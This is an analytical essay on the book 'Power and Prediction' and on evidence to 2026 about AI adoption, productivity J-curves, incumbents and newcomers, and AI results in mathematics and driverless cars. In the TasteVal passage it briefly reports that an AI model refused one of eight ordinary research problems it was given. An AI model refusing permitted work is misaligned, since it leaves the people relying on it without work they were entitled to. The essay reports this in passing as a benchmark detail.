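AI holds no power in this account, because people choose what it predicts and what to do with the result, but it can change who decides, where and when. Goldfarb gave the Technology Policy Institute a hypothetical example based on press reports, which he stressed were largely wrong, that Amazon was automatically dismissing warehouse workers. In the example, a manager in each warehouse used to judge the workers there. Headquarters then builds a tool that scores every worker's productivity, and sets a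 score below which workers receive a dismissal email. Someone at headquarters has now decided for all the warehouses at once, before knowing who will fall below that score.

Goldfarb concludes that a human, or a team of humans, is always responsible for such a decision, and that regulation should begin by working out who they are. This is more convincing as a rule about liability than as a description of control, because the person who set the score may never see most of the cases it settles, and may not know that good workers are being dismissed because of it. Goldfarb also limits the claim to present-day prediction tools, saying that machines able to do almost everything people do would need "a different economics".

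AI can also spread power to more people. London's taxi drivers spend about three years memorising the city's streets, but navigation apps let Uber drivers do the same work without that knowledge. Goldfarb thinks AI could similarly give nurses a more central role in medicine, because a key difference between their training and a doctor's is diagnosis, a prediction problem. AI concentrates power when one person can make the remaining judgments in advance for everyone, as in the warehouse example, and spreads it when people still have to judge case by case.

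People may resist better predictions if they stand to lose from them. When Major League Baseball tried a machine for calling balls and strikes, the superstars objected. Umpires had been favouring them by giving the best hitters a smaller strike zone and the best pitchers a larger one. In Flint, Michigan, two professors built a model to predict which houses had lead water pipes, and about 80 per cent of the pipes that the city dug up using the model contained lead. Residents whose pipes stayed in the ground complained, and politicians ordered crews to go street by street instead. The success rate fell to about 20 per cent. After a court ordered the city to follow the model again, it rose to about 70 per cent. Goldfarb sees this as a reason for optimism, because the separate prediction made it clear how much worse the city did when it ignored the model. But the crews could check each prediction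 as soon as they dug up the pipe, and few business decisions have such clear results.

### Newcomers, incumbents and early movers

Blockbuster, the American video rental chain, experimented early with video on demand but lost to Netflix. The authors say it held back for fear of antagonising its franchisees. The case is more about film delivery than AI, but it shows how a company can see a better system coming and still be unable to adopt it. Agrawal told Katsomitros that bonuses and promotions in a large company depend on how the business works today, and compared the resulting resistance to an immune system rejecting a transplant. He said that in most cases a new entrant makes the change.

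A startup has no existing staff to persuade and no old system to dismantle. Goldfarb contrasts Uber with the AI tools that other companies sold to taxi firms. Uber combined predictions of routes and demand with digital dispatch to create a new kind of transport service. One of the tools sold to taxi firms narrowed the gap between mediocre and excellent drivers by 14 per cent, which helped the drivers but left the taxi business as it was. More recently, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that younger American manufacturers fared better with AI than older ones.

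AT&T is a counterexample because it adopted Strowger's system late and kept its position. Independent telephone companies adopted the system first, and AT&T learned by watching them and buying some of them. In 1932 it still served nearly 80 per cent of American telephones. Few firms could repeat this, because AT&T was a regulated monopoly.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also advise firms to start early, because AI learns from the results of its predictions. A firm with a slightly better AI attracts more customers, who supply more data, which makes the AI better still. They expect this effect to be especially strong in self-driving cars, since nobody would want a car with a substantially worse driver. Gans adds that the firm must have feedback loops that show whether its predictions were correct.

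This advice is in tension with the rest of the argument. If nobody yet knows what the new systems will look like, an early mover may spend its money on the wrong one. If data brings success, large companies that already have customers may have the advantage, which is why Goldfarb wants antitrust law enforced vigorously. The book's case for newcomers is therefore strongest where the old organisation is the main obstacle and weakest where data is scarce. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call it an open question who will accumulate power through AI.

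### Redesigning a business from scratch

The authors offer firms a three-step method, the AI Systems Discovery Canvas, for finding a new system. A firm first states its mission. It then reduces the business to the fewest decisions it would need to achieve that mission if it had extremely good AI. Finally, it specifies the prediction and the judgment that each decision requires. Starting from scratch saves the firm from tracing how each existing rule affects all the others.

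The book applies the method to home insurance, which it reduces to three decisions. The last column of the table adds examples of the judgment people would still have to supply.

| Decision | What the AI predicts | Judgment still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing: whom to spend money on attracting | How likely a person is to buy, and how much they would be worth as a customer | How much growth is worth compared with profit now |
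| Underwriting: whether to insure a home, and at what premium | How likely a claim is, and how large | How much risk the insurer should bear |
| Claims: whether to pay | How likely the claim is to be legitimate | How much worse it is to refuse an honest claim than to pay a false one |

An insurer with good predictions for all three could be quicker and cheaper than its competitors. It could make a more radical change by predicting particular dangers in particular homes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a house has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of an electrical fire that would cost the insurer $200,000, an expected cost of $1,000 a year. A sensor that costs $300 a year and prevents half of such fires would save $500. The insurer could supply it free, cut the premium by $100 and still be $100 better off. In a house with a 0.1 per cent chance of fire, the same sensor would save only $100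 and would not be worth buying. Better prediction therefore lets the insurer reduce risk as well as charge for it, provided it can also choose, install and maintain the sensors.

The method does not address the people who would lose from the change. In this example, the insurer's profit rises while its premium income falls, so managers whose bonuses depend on premium income would have good reason to oppose the sensors. A firm could complete all three steps correctly and still face the kind of resistance the book describes at Blockbuster.

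## How was the book received, and how have its claims fared since 2022?

Reviewers mostly welcomed *Power and Prediction*. The IET's reviewer called it "a compelling essay". Jodi McGee, a market researcher writing in the trade magazine QRCA Views, finished it "feeling assured" that AI would transform life and work. Sohn (2024), reviewing it for the forecasting journal *Foresight*, thought the journal's readers should take great interest in a tool that promised better predictions and so better, cheaper decisions. All three wrote for practitioners. Kotlikoff, an economist, was criticizing the earlier book.

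McGee's summary shows how easy it is to misapply the book's categories. Her example of an application solution, which makes a new procedure possible, is a researcher using ChatGPT to draft discussion guides and analyse data. Researchers already did both, so by the book's definition this is a point solution.

The Rotman School of Management, where Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb work, promoted the book by recalling the "simple yet game-changing economics" of its predecessor. In disclosures for a later paper, all three report consulting work and investments in technology companies or startups, so they have some financial interest in businesses taking AI seriously.

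McElheran and colleagues cite the 2024 version of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's two-decision model when they argue for studying AI across a whole factory or firm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the 2021 version among its references, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) lists several papers by the three economists. Ercole (2026), in *The partial adoption trap*, contrasts "point-solution" with "system-change" AI in medicine but does not cite Agrawal, Gans or Goldfarb. The terms may have spread without attribution, or Ercole may have reached the distinction independently.

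### Is generative AI still prediction?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks after the book came out. According to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), generating text has since become the most common business use of AI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb replied in November 2024 with *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*. They argue that tools which write and draw are still prediction engines, and that companies which forget this will make strategic mistakes. Such tools depend on data, and in their view people must still judge when and how to use them.

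This is a reasonable description of how the tools work, but less so of how people use them. In the book's example of card fraud, the machine supplies a probability and the bank supplies the cost of each mistake. A chatbot asked to answer an angry customer supplies a finished letter. That letter already reflects choices about how apologetic to be and what to leave out, partly because developers trained the chatbot on people's opinions of good answers. The user can still reject the letter, but it combines the prediction and judgment that are separate in the fraud example.

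*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) was a harder test. It gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent, the same one for every participant, wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and their best attempt on each became the standard.

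Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each participant's experiments used. If the expert needed 20 hours on a graphics processor to reach a certain score and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. It refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone barely changed the figure.

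Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb define judgment as deciding how much each outcome is worth. The model did not have to do this, because Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen the problems and written the scoring rules. It only had to work out which experiments would raise the score fastest. Jaffe and Sherburn also count choosing the problem as part of research taste, but they did not test it.

The result is more awkward for a later paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. They single out "opportunity judgment", the ability to recognise a chance to start or improve a process, and find that tools which enhance thinking always complement it, though not necessarily other kinds of judgment. Choosing the next experiment looks much like recognising such a chance, so AI may be able to supply some opportunity judgment as well as make it more valuable.

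*Theory Is All You Need* criticizes the book's framework from the other side. It accepts that AI makes predictions from data but argues that people think differently, by forming theories and running experiments to generate new data. The TasteVal results weaken this contrast, since the models also designed experiments and learned from them. But *rTaste* (2026), which asked models to propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper, found that most proposals were sound but few opened a new direction. Most tested the original paper or extended it in ways that many researchers would have suggested.

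So people may still be better at deciding what is worth investigating. A fairer test would give people and AI the same budget and let both choose their own problems. *rTaste* proposes a similar test as a next step.

### Wide use, little reported effect

The Between Times are supposed to end when AI is widely adopted, so whether they have ended depends on what counts as adoption. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score large American companies' use of AI from 1 to 5, based on their annual filings. They also quote the US Census Bureau's survey for April 2026.

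| Source | What counts as adoption | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | An executive says the firm currently uses AI | 69% |
| US Census Bureau | The firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, score of 4 or 5 | The firm uses AI in production and expects financial results, or has gone further | 21% |
| Yu and colleagues, score of 5 only | AI is central to strategy and deeply embedded across the business | 11% |

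By the first measure the Between Times are over, but the gains have hardly begun. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 per cent of executives said AI had not affected productivity at their firm in the previous three years, and more than 90 per cent said it had not affected employment. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, which is less than half a per cent a year.

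Meanwhile, firms are using the tools much more. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and paid contractors, found that the amount of text ChatGPT produced for Enterprise customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that already had the product in June 2025, it grew about fourfold. Goldfarb told the Rotman School of Management that AI had, if anything, been an expense. He thought most companies were using it to do their old work slightly better, which did not repay the cost of data and training. That is the book's explanation, but the usage figures, like the older surveys, also fit the rival explanation.

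Ercole's model suggests how wide use of AI could persist without redesign. The running example is an AI scribe that writes up a doctor's consultations. Suppose, with invented figures, that using it only for notes brings a doctor a benefit of 3 and takes effort valued at 1, a net gain of 2. Reorganising appointments around it brings a direct benefit of 2 but takes effort valued at 4, a net loss of 2. If enough colleagues also reorganise, the clinic can treat more patients, and each reorganising doctor's share of that benefit is 6, which turns the loss of 2 into a gain of 4. Every doctor would be better off if they all reorganised, but none would gain by going first. A survey of the clinic could therefore show that every doctor had adopted AI even though none had reorganised their appointments.

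Ercole adds that doctors may doubt management's promise to share the gains, and that the temptation to break the promise grows with the size of the gains. This fills a gap in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's two-decision model, which assumes everyone wants what is best for the firm. But Ercole offers no data, and assumes that doctors who do not reorganise get none of the shared benefit. If they received it anyway, they could keep their own gain of 2 and also get the extra 6, so even a fully reorganised clinic could return to its old way of working.

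Software development provides measured evidence that a large gain in one task can produce a much smaller gain in final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). A bottleneck could explain the difference. If writing code were 36 per cent of the work behind a release and everything else took as long as before, writing it 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by about 30 per cent. The extra code may also have been less useful, since downloads did not rise to match.

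Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, make nearly the same argument as the book, with the same comparison to electric factories. They say most organisations use AI to speed up tasks within procedures designed before it existed, and that coding is one of the first fields where people are starting to rebuild the procedures themselves. They expect established firms to delay rebuilding until a new competitor forces them to do it. Their essay shows that the book's diagnosis still appeals to researchers in 2026, but they argue from examples and do not measure what rebuilding achieves.

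### The J-curve in factories and in national statistics

The closest thing to a test of the book's claim about systems is a study of American manufacturing by McElheran and colleagues. They worked with the US Census Bureau to collect data on AI use in 2017 and 2021, and combined it with performance records for tens of thousands of businesses up to 2022. Most of the AI in the study was the kind the book describes, from before ChatGPT.

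They report two very different estimates of the initial loss. The first compares plants that used more AI with plants that used less, adjusting for many other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in their index of AI use was associated with 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the inputs a plant uses.

The second estimate is a loss of about 44 per cent. It uses AI expertise at the plant as an instrumental variable, which assumes that expertise affects productivity only through whether the plant adopts AI. That assumption seems doubtful. The figure also applies only to marginal adopters, roughly the plants that adopted AI but would not have done so if they had lacked expertise. McElheran and colleagues do not think it represents businesses that were already well prepared.

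The losses were concentrated in older plants. The abandonment of structured management practices that had served these plants well, such as "lean" production, could explain about half of their losses. Plants using AI also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. They later grew faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 per cent higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021.

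This is good evidence that AI can disrupt the system around it and that its value depends on how the rest of the factory works. But the growth figures cover only businesses that survived, so they leave out any that the early losses ruined. The data also do not identify which plants redesigned their decisions around AI, so they cannot show that redesign caused the recovery.

Economists also use the J-curve to describe a measurement problem. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, explains that accountants record the cost of reorganising a business but do not count the result as output. Suppose 5 of a firm's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its procedures. The other 95 produce 5 per cent less than all 100 did, so productivity appears to fall, although the five have made something of lasting value. When the new procedures later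 raise output, measured productivity rises too much, because the accounts also omit them from the firm's inputs. McElheran and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the losses they found mainly to real disruption.

American labour productivity has grown by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, compared with about 1.5 per cent in the 2010s. Syverson doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, which began when investment in AI was still small, but thinks it may be contributing now. Productivity growth tended to rise more in industries that used more AI, though the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. The relationship is more than twice as strong without retail, where growth rose a great deal with little AI, but Syverson admits that it is risky to leave out an industry because it doesn't fit the pattern.

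He and two co-authors had earlier found that, with other technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade. Weak productivity figures would therefore not refute the theory. Strong figures could also have causes other than reorganisation.

Yu and colleagues found a different kind of J-curve. Profit margins dipped and then rose across companies ranked from no AI use to the most, but revenue per employee showed no link with AI use. They make no claim about cause. Their measure of AI use also depends partly on financial performance, because a company can score 5 only if AI is a core part of its "strategy and financial performance". About two-thirds of the top scorers are technology companies, some of which sell AI, so the higher margins may reflect demand for AI products as much as any reorganisation inside the companies.

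### Large results without a new system

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI producing major results before anyone had redesigned the field around it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Universities, journals and prizes were still organised as before.

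The two-decision model can accommodate this, because mathematics is unusually modular. A correct proof is valuable even if nobody else changes what they do, and software can check a formal proof in place of a referee. But the speed counts against any general rule that AI's largest achievements must wait for reorganisation. In mathematics, the pressure to reorganise came afterwards. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026) reported record submissions even after the main server for new papers limited how many each person could post.

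*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), by Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners, accepted that AI could solve major problems but argued that solutions were only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's terms, this is a dispute about judgment, because it concerns the payoff from a solution, and producing proofs faster cannot settle it.

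Driverless cars are a more mixed case. Three years after Gans expressed doubts about them to IESE Business School, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). By the company's own analysis, they were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo is evidence for the book's view that newcomers create new systems, because it had to build a complete taxi service. But it did so on ordinary streets, without waiting for cities to change, so its cars had to deal with road closures and police signals that were part of a system designed for human drivers. This approach showed its limits in November 2026, when California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were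 holding back traffic.

### From cheap prediction to cheap genius

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have since turned to AI that creates knowledge. *Genius on Demand* (2025) models a manager who assigns each question to one of two kinds of knowledge worker. Routine workers apply what people already know, and geniuses work out new answers.

In the model, a question lies at distance *d* from a question with a known answer. A routine worker's answer is worth 1 − *d/q*, which falls to zero at distance *q*. Beyond that, guessing is too risky. A genius's answer is worth 1 − *ηd²*, because new knowledge is harder to create the further it is from existing knowledge. The table uses *q* = 0.25 and *η* = 2, chosen only for illustration.

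| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Genius | Gain from using the genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If geniuses are scarce, the manager should give them questions just beyond the reach of routine workers, not the most remote ones. When AI geniuses arrive, the manager at first keeps this rule and gives them the kind of questions human geniuses used to get, while the human geniuses move on to questions even further from existing knowledge. Later the manager changes the rule and gives AI the routine questions too. If AI is nearly as efficient as a human genius, routine workers may lose all their work.

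The book's main idea holds here, since the largest effect comes when the manager changes the rule. But Agrawal and colleagues define the short run as the time before that change, so their model does not predict how long it lasts. Their description of the short run also fits the mathematics of 2026 poorly, because AI solved problems that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

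Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb still expect organisations to be the bottleneck. Wladawsky-Berger reports that in a 2025 paper, Agrawal and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek warn that institutions, skills and economic models are struggling to keep pace with AI. Agrawal and Gans, whom Wladawsky-Berger quoted in March 2026, point out that an AI's proposal may be persuasive on paper and still fail because of poor data, governance or the people involved. Businesses have no equivalent of proof-checking software, so Agrawal and Gans advise them to run pilots, audits and controlled comparisons, and to set up ways to share what they learn.
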